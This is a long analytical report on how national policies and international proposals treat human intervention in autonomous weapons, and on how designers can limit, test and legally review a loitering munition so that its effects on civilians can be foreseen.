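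A human's ability to intervene matters more in the approval process. The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Such weapons can skip a special senior review if they defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones against material targets such as incoming missiles. All other lethal autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for urgent military need. The brigade's munition would need the review even with a perfect video link, because it is used to attack rather than defend. The United States therefore permits weapons that nobody can stop after activation, if senior officials have accepted them.

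#### The case for flexibility and the objections to it

Jamming is the best argument for this flexibility. CSIS describes the continuous link to an operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, most of which crash or drift off course when electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts it. If a rule required a working link at every moment, an enemy could disable the weapon with a jammer. Operating through a link also takes people, typically three to six for a Ukrainian or Russian mission with a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera.

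Supporters of intervention can reply that a weapon could stand down when it loses its communications link. The commander would lose a strike, but the weapon would not kill anyone whom a supervisor would have spared. Losing the strike may be tolerable for a brigade hunting air-defence vehicles, but much less so for a ship under missile attack.

A second objection is that a human's judgement can be out of date by the time the weapon attacks. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a specific formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks in the area, and who would be responsible if doing so broke the law.

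The directive addresses this problem better than Just Security suggests. Under the directive, a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, is not a "specific target group", so a swarm that attacks any tank it finds has gone beyond the operator's choice. The clause on the commander's intentions also suggests that the drones should stop or ask for new instructions. But they can do either only if their software detects that the formation has dissolved, and a designer would have to build and test that ability.

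The formula also relies on the Pentagon to supervise itself. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The tenets also come from a 2021 memo, not the directive, so the survey does not show that anyone violated the directive. But it gives some reason to doubt that good intentions about monitoring will reach the people who build the systems.

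NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes revised Pentagon targeting doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and includes a warning that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements can both be true because the doctrine chapter concerns the future and the official was describing the present.

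A Senate committee wants to make the formula more specific. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its draft defence bill would require systems to allow supervision by human operators and include ways to intervene or terminate. It would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data for controllers, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. This would be a change for designers, who would have to make intervention possible. In the same draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it evidently sees no conflict between supervision and wide deployment. Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill in mid-November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

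The Pentagon's directive requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, and its AI principles include "traceable" and "reliable". Yet according to Human Rights Watch, the United States was among the states that insisted on the changes that removed these same words from the GGE's text. The United States therefore probably objects to turning good engineering practice into an international standard, not to the properties themselves.

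### The British version

The United Kingdom also ties the human role to context. Its main rule is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. JSP 936 tells project teams how to apply five principles the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Teams must assess ethical risks, and the ministry's organisations appoint senior officers who are accountable for the responsible use of AI.

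The ministry's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, addresses intervention more directly. It rejects weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement", but that involvement can be either live supervision or operating parameters that people set beforehand. The ministry's example is a ship whose defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react. A stop control would add little protection there because the operator could not use it in time.

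The example is persuasive for a ship at sea, where the incoming object is almost certainly a missile and few civilians are nearby, but much less so for a munition that spends two hours over an inhabited valley. The British wording can cover both cases, but it leaves the ministry to decide which kind of involvement each one needs, although JSP 936 makes it easier to find out who decided.

The British and American rules also differ in scope. JSP 936 covers AI throughout defence, including office software. The American directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they contain AI, with a few exceptions such as mines. A loitering munition that uses simple fixed rules to home in on radar signals is therefore clearly covered by the American directive but may fall outside JSP 936.

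### Russia and Turkey

Russia opposes any general standard of control. In its working papers for the GGE it has argued that "meaningful human control" has no basis in law and politicises the debate. It accepts that humans should control these weapons, but wants each state to choose the means. The papers list several possible measures:

- making the weapon more reliable and more tolerant of faults
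- limiting the types of target, and the duration, area and scale of use
- intervening promptly to deactivate the weapon
- testing it in realistic conditions and training its operators

This list is largely sound as engineering and overlaps heavily with the measures the GGE discussed. Russia's legal argument also has some force. IHL mostly prescribes results, such as sparing civilians, and lets armed forces choose how to achieve them. If a state can meet its duties by limiting a weapon to a narrow target profile over an airfield with no civilians present, it can reasonably question why a radio link to an operator should also be a legal requirement.

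But a list of options does not guarantee any particular safeguard. A state could choose reliability and a time limit, leave out deactivation, and still claim to have followed the list. This matters most when circumstances change after activation, because neither a reliable sensor nor a time limit lets an operator call off the attack if a bus stops beside the target.

Russia may already have a weapon that operators cannot deactivate while jamming blocks their radio link. Just Security reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed the V2U loitering munition in February 2025 and it can operate under such jamming. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. These claims come from Russia's opponent in the war, and CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest.

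Turkey took a more limited position on the last evening of the September 2026 session. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement in the GGE's report create no legal standards beyond existing IHL. She added that nobody should read them as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use.

Read literally, Turkey's statement rules out very little. Many supporters of intervention would accept a munition that flies to the valley by itself if an operator can call it off during the search, even though it is not under constant direct control. The statement matters more because Turkey could later rely on it to refuse new requirements. If control creates no new standard, a state that considers pre-set limits sufficient under IHL does not have to add a stop command. Turkey also opposes using the GGE's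 work as the basis for a binding instrument.

Its caution has a practical justification, since requiring direct control in every phase would prohibit even autonomous navigation, which harms nobody by itself. But the dispute is mainly about the decision to strike, which this objection doesn't address.

### The Red Cross: bans first, then limits

The ICRC starts from what a weapon may attack and how well its user can foresee the effects. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restore the rule that all other autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature.

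In August 2026 the ICRC proposed precise wording for the ban on weapons that target people. It would prohibit developing or using a weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or one whose target profile represents people. A designer could still use a tank's outline as a target profile, but not a soldier's heat signature. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killing, because those people may be civilians, wounded or surrendering. It also fears that such weapons would spread to police forces, criminals and armed groups.

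These bans and restrictions reduce how much depends on a supervisor. If a munition can attack only tanks, its user does not need to watch for a target that becomes a civilian object again. But the restriction does not protect people near the tank, so the ICRC cannot rely on it alone. Its 2021 recommendations also called for limits on duration, area and scale, use only where civilians are absent, and effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation.

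States that consider existing law sufficient object that the ICRC is asking for new rules. The ICRC agrees that several of its proposals go beyond existing IHL and argues that they are necessary for that reason. Another drawback is military, because an army could no longer use autonomous weapons against requisitioned lorries, however many soldiers or shells the lorries carried. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons has no numerical threshold, so states could agree to it and still disagree about which weapons it covers.

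### States and campaigners that want binding rules

Before the Review Conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 states wanted binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. Campaigners and some of the states that want binding rules use "meaningful human control" as the standard, but agreeing that rules should be binding does not settle what they should require of the human.

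Their main argument is that nobody can settle every judgement in advance, since proportionality depends on who is there when the munition strikes. Unlike a time limit, a person with up-to-date information about the target area can take this into account. A binding rule would also stop states from deciding for themselves when they may do without such a person.

The usual reply is that some weapons work only because nobody has to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch partly accepts this, saying that absolute control is not required. It is more sceptical that autonomous weapons are safe if states use them far from civilians. Supporters of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, often argued that states could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but states that owned them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. Human Rights Watch therefore wants the available human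 control to determine where a state may use a weapon, rather than requiring less control in places far from civilians.

The comparison is a fair warning about promises of restraint, but it is weaker where the limits are built into the weapon. Unlike a cluster bomb, an autonomous munition can carry a map of permitted areas and attack only within them. But the owner usually controls the map and can redraw it. "Meaningful" is also no more exact than "appropriate", as Just Security points out. A treaty that used the word without requiring a minimum time to intervene or a recent look at the target would leave designers about as uncertain as the American directive does.

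### What each position would require of a designer

Suppose a manufacturer offers the brigade's munition without a radio link, but with a fixed search area and self-destruction after two hours. The senior officials could approve it under the American directive. Russia and Turkey could accept it as a matter of national choice. British officials would have to justify the lack of supervision for the intended use. The Senate committee's text would probably exclude it, since nobody could supervise it or intervene. It would also fall short of the ICRC's recommendations on supervision and of the control Human Rights Watch wants at the time of attack.

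| Position | Must a human be able to intervene after activation? | What the designer would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | No, but unsupervised lethal weapons need senior approval | Limits on time and area, with termination or a request for input; clear controls and status feedback |
| US Senate committee text, not law in mid-November 2026 | Yes | Supervision, means to intervene or terminate, manual fail-safes, monitoring data, targeting records |
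| United Kingdom, JSP 936 and 2022 policy | Depends on the context | Live supervision or pre-set limits, with an assessment of the ethical risks |
| Russia | Each state decides | The state's own mix of reliability, limits and deactivation |
| Turkey | Not constantly or in every phase | Whatever the state's existing legal obligations require |
| ICRC | Yes, in addition to strict limits | Foreseeable effects, target profiles only of objects military by nature, supervision and timely deactivation |
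| Human Rights Watch | Yes, in some meaningful form at the time of attack | Enough time to use any stop control, recent parameters, no targeting of people |

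## Designing the weapon so that its effects can be foreseen

A commander can limit a weapon only in the ways its design allows. If the brigade's loitering munition carried a heat sensor but no camera, nobody could load a target profile that distinguishes an air-defence vehicle from an excavator by its outline. If it lacked dependable navigation, the staff could not keep it inside a search area, and if it lacked a radio receiver, no operator could call it off. Engineers who trained its software on pictures of vehicles in the desert would also have made it perform badly under trees, perhaps without noticing. An army can replace software later, but adding a new sensor or radio usually requires altering the airframe and repeating the tests.

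Much therefore depends on what the buyer asks for. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) made this point in a note, published by UNODA, for an event at the GGE's March 2026 session. According to the note, procurement is the phase in which states conduct the legal reviews and specify how people will interact with the weapon.

Designers still have to work backwards from the attack in which the weapon will be used. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) criticise the tendency to give every phase of a weapon's life equal importance. They derive the requirements for design and testing from what the user needs in a specific attack, which is "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in that place. They also hold that human involvement in the earlier phases cannot replace control at the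 point of use. Designers cannot know where the weapon will be used, so the design has to include limits that a later user can tighten.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper for the GGE, distinguishes narrow predictability, which means knowing how a system will carry out its task, from broad predictability, which means knowing the outcome. A landmine is highly predictable in the narrow sense, because enough weight on the plate sets it off, but hardly predictable in the broad sense, because nobody knows who will step on it. The ICRC concludes that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense, because its surroundings trigger it. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense.

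Engineers can often tell whether a problem lies in the machine or in the environment by replaying a flight's sensor recording. The problem is in the machine if they cannot explain why the software matched an excavator to a target. If the software responded to a vehicle as they expected, but nobody expected the vehicle to be there, the problem is in the environment, and a better network will not solve it.

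In machine learning, engineers train software to recognise vehicles from many labelled images instead of writing the rules themselves. A training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The trained software may respond to something useful, such as the shape of a missile launcher, or to something accidental, such as the mud around the military vehicles in the training pictures. Either can produce the right answer on similar pictures, so engineers can't tell from a good score which one the software uses. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the quality, availability and bias of data among the causes of unpredictable and potentially harmful outcomes.

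*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that weapons with modern AI may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and argues that they need distinct treatment because existing treaties do not separate them from older autonomous weapons. Separate rules for AI are sensible for problems within the weapon itself, but they would not cover a munition with simple, fully understood software that flies over a busy road.

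Holland Michel (2020), in the UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked*, says AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. The reasons matter because a network that relies on mud to identify targets will fail in dry weather. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), from the Lieber Institute for the law of war at the West Point military academy, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. A good trial record is some evidence that it can, but only for conditions like those of the trials.

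Boulanin and colleagues mention excluding machine learning that nobody can predict or explain as one possible limit. This would make target recognition considerably worse, since hand-written rules work badly on camouflaged or half-hidden vehicles. As a compromise, a designer could use a neural network to identify possible targets but also require a simple second condition, for instance that the vehicle is emitting a military radar signal. The network might still misidentify an excavator for obscure reasons, but the weapon would not attack it because an excavator emits no such signal.

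Several munitions working together can also produce results that nobody designed. Suppose one munition in a swarm marks a vehicle as a probable target, a second counts that mark as evidence, and a third counts two confirmations, so that a single weak match is treated as three. A designer can prevent this by letting the munitions share their positions but not their target identifications, though the swarm then loses some of its ability to find targets together. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the size of the swarm. Ten munitions that can all influence one another form 45 pairs, and fifty form 1,225.

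Requiring three munitions to agree before any of them attacks may prevent few mistakes if they run the same software and view an object from similar angles. If each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of mistaking a given tractor for a target, all three would do so only once in a billion cases. But munitions this similar may well make the same mistake, and the chance then stays close to 1 in 1,000. Munitions with different kinds of sensor are less likely to share a mistake, but such a swarm costs more to build and test. The ICRC counts swarm technology, along with AI in targeting, among the developments that risk eroding existing limits on autonomous weapons.

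### Types of target

A target profile may use heat, weight, density, speed, electromagnetic signals or images. Boulanin and colleagues recommend specific profiles but warn that technical features are not enough on their own, because an object's legal protection can change while it looks the same. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that recently carried soldiers but has gone back to civilian use. Image software has improved a great deal since 2020, but even software that recognised buses perfectly would not detect that change.

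If the target profile is limited to objects that are military by nature, recognising an object is nearly enough to establish that it is a lawful target. But the weapon then cannot attack civilian lorries requisitioned for military use, and evasion becomes easier because an enemy who knows the profile can hide the features it depends on. If the munition attacks only vehicles with an active radar, for example, crews can avoid attack by switching the radar off, although an air-defence vehicle with its radar off is also less dangerous to aircraft.

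An unlawful strike by a weapon that worked as designed is a sign that the target profile was poorly chosen. Engineers who examine the recording find that the object matched the profile, so there is no malfunction to repair. Trials can reveal the problem earlier if the people checking the matches keep rejecting the same kind of civilian object.

### Area and duration

A larger area contains more objects that the software can mistake for a target. The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. There are 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. The munition examines each of them once, and each time has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of misidentifying the vehicle as a target. The chance of getting all of them right is 0.999 multiplied by itself once for every vehicle, so the chance of at least one error is

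P = 1 − 0.999^(2 × area in km²)

| Area searched | Civilian vehicles | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km² | 10 | 1% |
| 25 km² | 50 | 5% |
| 100 km² | 200 | 18% |
| 400 km² | 800 | 55% |

The software is the same in every row. Over 25 square kilometres, the staff would probably see no error, but over 400 they would more likely than not see at least one. Reducing the area requires no engineering work. To keep the chance of an error at 5 per cent over 400 square kilometres, engineers would have to reduce the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 15,600, which is much harder to achieve and to demonstrate in tests.

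The model does not account for civilian vehicles clustering in villages and on roads. It also treats errors as independent, which they rarely are. If the software always mistakes one type of harvester for a launcher, that error is impossible where nobody owns one and almost certain at harvest time. The model also leaves out decoys and jamming, which can raise the error rate, and harm to people standing beside a correctly identified target. In one respect it overestimates the risk, because a munition that destroys itself on its first strike may hit a real target before it reaches the vehicle it would have misidentified.

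An area limit without a time limit also controls only part of the exposure, because the munition can search the same area repeatedly. If it flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its sensors cover a strip 500 metres wide, it searches 50 square kilometres an hour and finishes the 25-square-kilometre box in half an hour. In the remaining hour and a half it can search the box three more times. If every pass brings an independent chance of error, the risk rises from 5 to 18 per cent. If the munition classifies the same vehicle the same way every time, the risk stays at 5 per cent as long as the same vehicles remain there. The actual risk is probably between the two, since light and viewing angle change and new vehicles drive in.

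A short duration also gives the staff's knowledge of the valley less time to go out of date, a benefit the formula doesn't include. But it makes the munition less persistent, so air-defence crews can hide under a bridge until its time runs out, and the brigade then has to send another. A designer can reduce this problem by letting users choose among several durations up to a fixed maximum, instead of giving every munition the longest flight its battery allows. Missions of many hours raise further questions about expiry and self-deactivation.

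Area limits work best when people also control who enters the area. Boulanin and colleagues describe exclusion zones for civilian ships and aircraft at sea and in the air, and barriers and warnings on land. Designers can also program no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other mapped places. All of these measures need upkeep. Armies fenced and marked minefields for decades, but Boulanin and colleagues find that this ultimately failed to protect civilians. Designers who rely too much on the map risk a strike just outside the permitted area, or on a school inside it that opened after the survey.

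### Number and force of engagements

Capping the number of strikes limits how many times a weapon can repeat a mistake, though it doesn't make the first mistake less likely. A drone with eight missiles that misidentifies a farmer's harvester as a launcher will probably misidentify the neighbour's harvester for the same reason. If the drone has to stop after two strikes and wait for fresh authorisation, someone has a chance to look at the results before it fires again.

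The limit weakens some uses of the weapon more than others. A ship's defences may face twenty missiles within a minute, and if they could engage only two, the rest could sink the ship. For the brigade, a pause between strikes gives surviving vehicles time to scatter, and jamming may block the new authorisation. A designer can make the limit adjustable, with a low default for attacks on land and a higher one for defence against missiles at sea.

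In a swarm, the limit has to apply to the swarm as a whole. If each munition is limited to one strike, a swarm of twenty can still carry out twenty attacks. Boulanin and colleagues expect users to know the type and number of munitions that the weapon can deliver in an attack, since otherwise they cannot estimate the harm to civilians nearby. A small warhead makes each error less harmful, but may fail to destroy an armoured target.

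An incident report reveals a bad limit when the first strike was a mistake and several more followed before anyone could find out.

### Changing the mission or learning in use

To follow the GGE's clause against weapons that change their own mission parameters, a designer has to decide which parts of the software may change after activation. The simplest option is to freeze everything that affects identification, selection and engagement. The weapon then operates with the same software that people tested, and two munitions from the same batch respond the same way to the same image.

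However, frozen software becomes outdated. If the enemy welds metal cages onto its vehicles, the munition will keep failing to recognize them until engineers retrain the network. An army fighting an inventive opponent will face this problem within weeks. A weapon that adapted during the mission would in theory avoid it.

A weapon that learns during an attack usually has no confirmed identifications to learn from. Suppose an armed drone adds every vehicle it has struck to its examples of valid targets. If it wrongly strikes a lorry, the next lorry becomes a better match, and each further mistake reinforces the error. Engineers can detect this by running the software on the same recording before and after a mission. If it matches different objects the second time, it no longer selects targets as it did when people approved the attack.

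A mission can also widen without the weapon learning anything. The manufacturer may have installed a rule that makes the munition look for any armoured vehicle if it finds no air-defence vehicle within ninety minutes. If the staff chose this fallback during planning, they have authorised it. But if it is a default setting they never saw, they have lost control over the type of target, even though the code works as written.

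A munition can have more freedom in navigation, because an evasive turn changes where it flies but not what it may attack, provided it stays inside the approved area. Turkey reads the adopted report as also allowing self-protection, but this is harder to permit safely, because a munition that may shoot at whatever threatens it in effect has a second target profile.

Armies can keep much of the benefit of learning by retraining the munition's network on the ground instead of letting it adapt in flight. The munition records what its sensors detect, engineers label the recordings and retrain the network, and crews load the new version after more tests. This may take days or weeks, which is a real disadvantage compared with adapting in flight, but it lets people find errors in what the network has learned before the weapon acts on them.

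### What the weapon does when it is uncertain or faulty

Recognition software usually scores each object, and the weapon treats those scoring above a threshold as targets. In another invented example, a strict threshold lets the munition find 70 of 100 real air-defence vehicles and mistake 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for them. A looser threshold finds 95 but mistakes 1 in 100. Over the 25-square-kilometre box with its 50 civilian vehicles, the looser setting raises the chance of at least one such mistake from 5 per cent to about 40. However, the strict setting misses 30 of every 100 air-defence vehicles, compared with 5 for the looser one.

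A threshold helps when the software gives an image a low score. It is less useful with objects unlike anything in the training pictures, because a network can give those a high score too. Designers therefore need checks that do not rely on the score, such as a second sensor or a rule against attacks in weather in which the software has not been tested. Boulanin and colleagues report that existing robotic sentry guns instead pass control to a human once they detect a target.

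Designers also need to plan for faults. The study lists stopping, self-destruction and returning to a specific area as possible responses when a weapon malfunctions or exceeds its limits in time or space. But the weapon first has to detect the problem. If jamming corrupts its satellite navigation, the munition may be five kilometres outside its permitted area while its software still places it in the middle. A second way of measuring position, such as comparing the ground below with stored images, lets the software detect the discrepancy and disarm the warhead.

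An enemy can trigger self-destruction by jamming the munition's navigation, just as it can by jamming the radio link. Designers can reduce this risk by making the navigation harder to jam, or by letting the munition leave the area and try again. Self-destruction over a village may also cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

If the munition attacks too rarely, its crew will be tempted to lower the threshold for attack, and may do so mid-campaign without knowing how many more civilian vehicles they are putting at risk. A control panel that displayed only "sensitivity: low, medium, high" would make this more likely. The manufacturer can instead fix a minimum threshold and display the expected error rate next to each setting.

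### Whether tight limits remove the military value

An officer might object that these limits defeat the purpose of the weapon. The brigade wants an autonomous munition because it does not know where the air-defence vehicles are and cannot count on a radio link. If the staff knew the valley well enough to foresee every effect, they could perhaps send an ordinary guided missile. Russia went further at the preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and said that autonomous weapons already offered big advantages, which could significantly reduce the harm from their use.

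Past practice contradicts the general version of this objection. Boulanin and colleagues find that armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades, always with strict limits on what the weapon may attack, where, when and for how long. Missile defences are valuable because they react faster than people, and they can do that without roaming. Commanders also have reason to want predictable weapons, since they have to plan around them and keep their own troops out of danger.

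However, this evidence comes mostly from defensive systems. According to the study, loitering munitions were the only real form of offensive autonomous weapon in service in 2020, and most were meant to have human supervisors. The evidence does not show that a munition searching for hidden vehicles without a communications link would still be useful under the same limits.

In the area example, suppose the brigade divides 400 square kilometres among sixteen munitions, each with its own box of 25 square kilometres. Every munition complies with a tight limit, but together they still examine 800 civilian vehicles, and the chance of at least one error is still 55 per cent. Small boxes reduce the total risk only if somebody uses them to exclude part of the area from the search.

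Suppose 600 of the 800 civilian vehicles are in 100 square kilometres around the villages and the main road. If the staff exclude that quarter of the area, the munitions can still search the other three quarters, where only 200 civilian vehicles remain, and the risk falls to 18 per cent. The harm this limit prevents far outweighs the loss of search area. An enemy who notices the limit may move the air-defence vehicles into the villages. The brigade would then need a remotely controlled drone or soldiers on the ground to attack them, though it would have to take great care there with any weapon.

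The objection is therefore right about one use, a wide search for loosely defined targets among civilians, where the freedom that makes the weapon valuable also makes its effects hard to foresee. The ICRC went further in 2019 and doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL except in "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". An empty airfield clearly fits that description, and three quarters of the brigade's area might.

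Military pressure may work against such limits. The ICRC reported in December 2025 that the constraints on where, and against what, such weapons may be used were loosening. How a designer builds in a limit therefore matters. An army can change a threshold or a map in minutes, but it cannot make a munition's two-hour battery last three hours or add a second warhead.

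## Testing and legally reviewing the weapon before use and after changes

The manufacturer of the brigade's munition may claim that it mistakes only 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target. Before anyone relies on this figure, engineers have to test the weapon, and lawyers have to decide whether its use could be lawful. The lawyers need the engineers' results to know how often the weapon confuses launchers with tractors.

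### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose testers remove the munition's warhead and fly it past n civilian vehicles, and it correctly ignores all of them. Its reliability R is the probability that it correctly ignores any one vehicle. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is R^n. A munition with a reliability of only 90 per cent would still pass ten trials in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so ten successes are weak evidence of high reliability.

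The testers therefore choose n so that a munition worse than claimed would rarely pass by luck. At a confidence level C of 95 per cent, they accept a 5 per cent chance of a lucky pass, which means R^n = 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

| Reliability claimed | Failure rate | Trials without failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
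| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, requires about ten times as many trials. The test's 95 per cent confidence level means that a munition below the claimed reliability would pass at most once in twenty attempts. If the manufacturer runs five separate tests, a munition that just misses the standard has a 23 per cent chance of passing at least one, and a reviewer who sees only that result would not know about the other four.

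A test can allow for failures, but it then needs more trials. To support 99 per cent reliability, testers need 473 trials if they allow one failure and 628 if they allow two. They have to choose how many failures to allow beforehand, because otherwise they could keep testing until the figures look good.

Good weapons can also fail the test. A munition that is exactly 99 per cent reliable has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a munition must fail no more than about once in 2,800 trials. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to prefer easy trials.

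Even 99 per cent accuracy may be far too low. The search of 400 square kilometres required an error rate of about 1 in 15,600, and testers would need about 46,700 encounters without a mistake to demonstrate that rate.

Testers also have to count missed targets separately from civilian vehicles that the munition mistakes for targets, because a munition that never attacks anything would pass every trial with civilian vehicles.

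### Why the result holds only for conditions like those tested

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the encounters the weapon will have in use. Suppose the testers' 299 pictures show only 30 tractors, each from about ten similar angles. If the software always treats the same tractor the same way, they have only 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without failure support a reliability of only about 90 per cent.

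An overall score can also hide a condition that the testers barely covered. If 290 of 299 successful trials took place in clear weather and 9 in snow, the results support a reliability of only about 72 per cent in snow. The munition may perform much better than that, but 9 trials are too few to show it.

The mix of conditions also affects the error rate. In another illustration, the munition makes no mistakes in dry weather but misidentifies 20 per cent of civilian vehicles in rain. If 10 per cent of the trials take place in rain, its measured error rate is about 2 per cent. If it rains during 60 per cent of its missions, the unchanged weapon has an error rate of 12 per cent in use.

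More trials of the same kind would not solve this problem. A million encounters on a dry test range would establish the error rate there very precisely, but not the error rate on wet roads in a valley where farmers use a different make of tractor.

### From intended use to trial conditions

Testers have to begin with a statement of intended use that specifies the targets, the terrain, the seasons, the longest flight and the civilian objects likely to be nearby. "For use against enemy air defences" is too vague for testers to know whether they need to include snow, villages or harvest traffic.

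At the GGE's session on 1 September 2026, Singapore said the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate relied on ICRC commentaries under which reviewers assess a weapon's effects in its normal, intended or expected use. This keeps the task manageable, since nobody can test every conceivable misuse. However, expected use can include uses the manual does not permit. If crews are likely to lower the munition's threshold because it attacks too rarely, testers should include the lower setting.

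The number of conditions to test grows quickly. Three kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, day and night, and jamming on or off make 36 combinations, which would require 10,764 encounters at 299 trials each. Testers can combine conditions if they have reason to believe the differences between them don't matter, or the army can restrict the weapon to fewer conditions. Excluding night missions, for example, would halve the number of trials.

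A scenario manual that Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote for UNIDIR can help test teams find conditions they have overlooked. It covers land, sea and air operations, both in wars between states and in conflicts involving armed groups. Users add their own weapon, military doctrine and legal obligations, then vary the circumstances. UNIDIR held workshops with these scenarios on four mornings of the GGE's last session.

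In the valley, for example, a reviewer could keep the weapon and the target the same but add refugees on the road. If the staff cannot say which limit would then prevent a strike, the testers need a trial with a crowded road. A tabletop exercise like this helps testers choose what to measure, but it does not measure error rates itself, and the manual provides no legal conclusions.

### Simulation

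Once testers know which conditions matter, they can simulate many of them. A computer feeds artificial camera and heat images to the munition's recognition software, which can process thousands of encounters overnight. They can also simulate events that would be dangerous or rare in the field, such as a bus stopping beside a target vehicle during the dive.

But the simulator contains only what its programmers put into it. If they left out tractors with trailers, no amount of simulation will show whether the munition misidentifies them. Testers can check for such gaps by flying past real vehicles, recreating the flights in the simulator and comparing the software's scores for each vehicle. If the scores differ, testers should not count the simulated successes towards the 2,995.

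States disagreed about whether the GGE's text should require simulations to be "realistic", a word the chair had dropped. In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Mexico argued that test conditions must reflect the unpredictability of combat because of the systems' limitations and possible algorithmic bias. Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Spain would have accepted a requirement for testing and evaluation without further detail.

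Singapore and Panama supported alternative wording from the ICRC, and Mexico could accept the ICRC's idea of representative conditions. "Representative" is the better word because a simulated desert may look real and still be useless for testing a munition that will search a forest.

The chair had also deleted "variable", and Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security feared that states could then test a weapon in a few environments that did not match its actual use. They proposed testing in "representative and anticipated operational environments", with simulation as one possible method. This wording puts the purpose of the test before the technique and addresses the British point that simulation may sometimes be unnecessary.

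The campaign Stop Killer Robots says in *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March, that even realistic simulations cannot reliably test more complex weapons. It accepts that they can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons (those that always give the same output for the same input) will behave.

The warning is sound, but determinism is not quite the right criterion for when it applies. A frozen neural network can give the same answer every time it receives the same image, yet nobody may know what it will do with a slightly different one. Simulation can still reveal failures in such a network, but it is much weaker evidence that no others exist.

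### Field trials

Field trials expose the munition to conditions that programmers tend to leave out, such as a dirty lens, engine vibration or a crew that loads the wrong map. Ordinary soldiers should therefore operate it, rather than the manufacturer's engineers. Because the brigade relies on the munition's limits, testers must also check whether it stays inside its area, responds to a stop command and disarms itself when its time runs out, including when several things go wrong at once.

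Live shots are expensive because each one destroys a munition. At an assumed price of $50,000 each, 299 shots would cost about $15 million, and 2,995 about $150 million. Testers can instead fly the munition's sensors and software past vehicles on an aircraft and record when the munition would have attacked. They can then use fewer live shots to check the dive, fuse and warhead. This lets them measure the recognition rate, which requires thousands of encounters, separately from the mechanical failure rate, for which an army may accept a less demanding standard.

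### Deception and jamming

The formula is of little help against a capable enemy. Testers can estimate how often mistakes occur in ordinary trials, but an enemy who discovers that a certain painted tarpaulin makes a lorry look like a launcher will keep using it. The munition could have no failures in 2,995 normal encounters and still fail in nearly every encounter with a disguised lorry.

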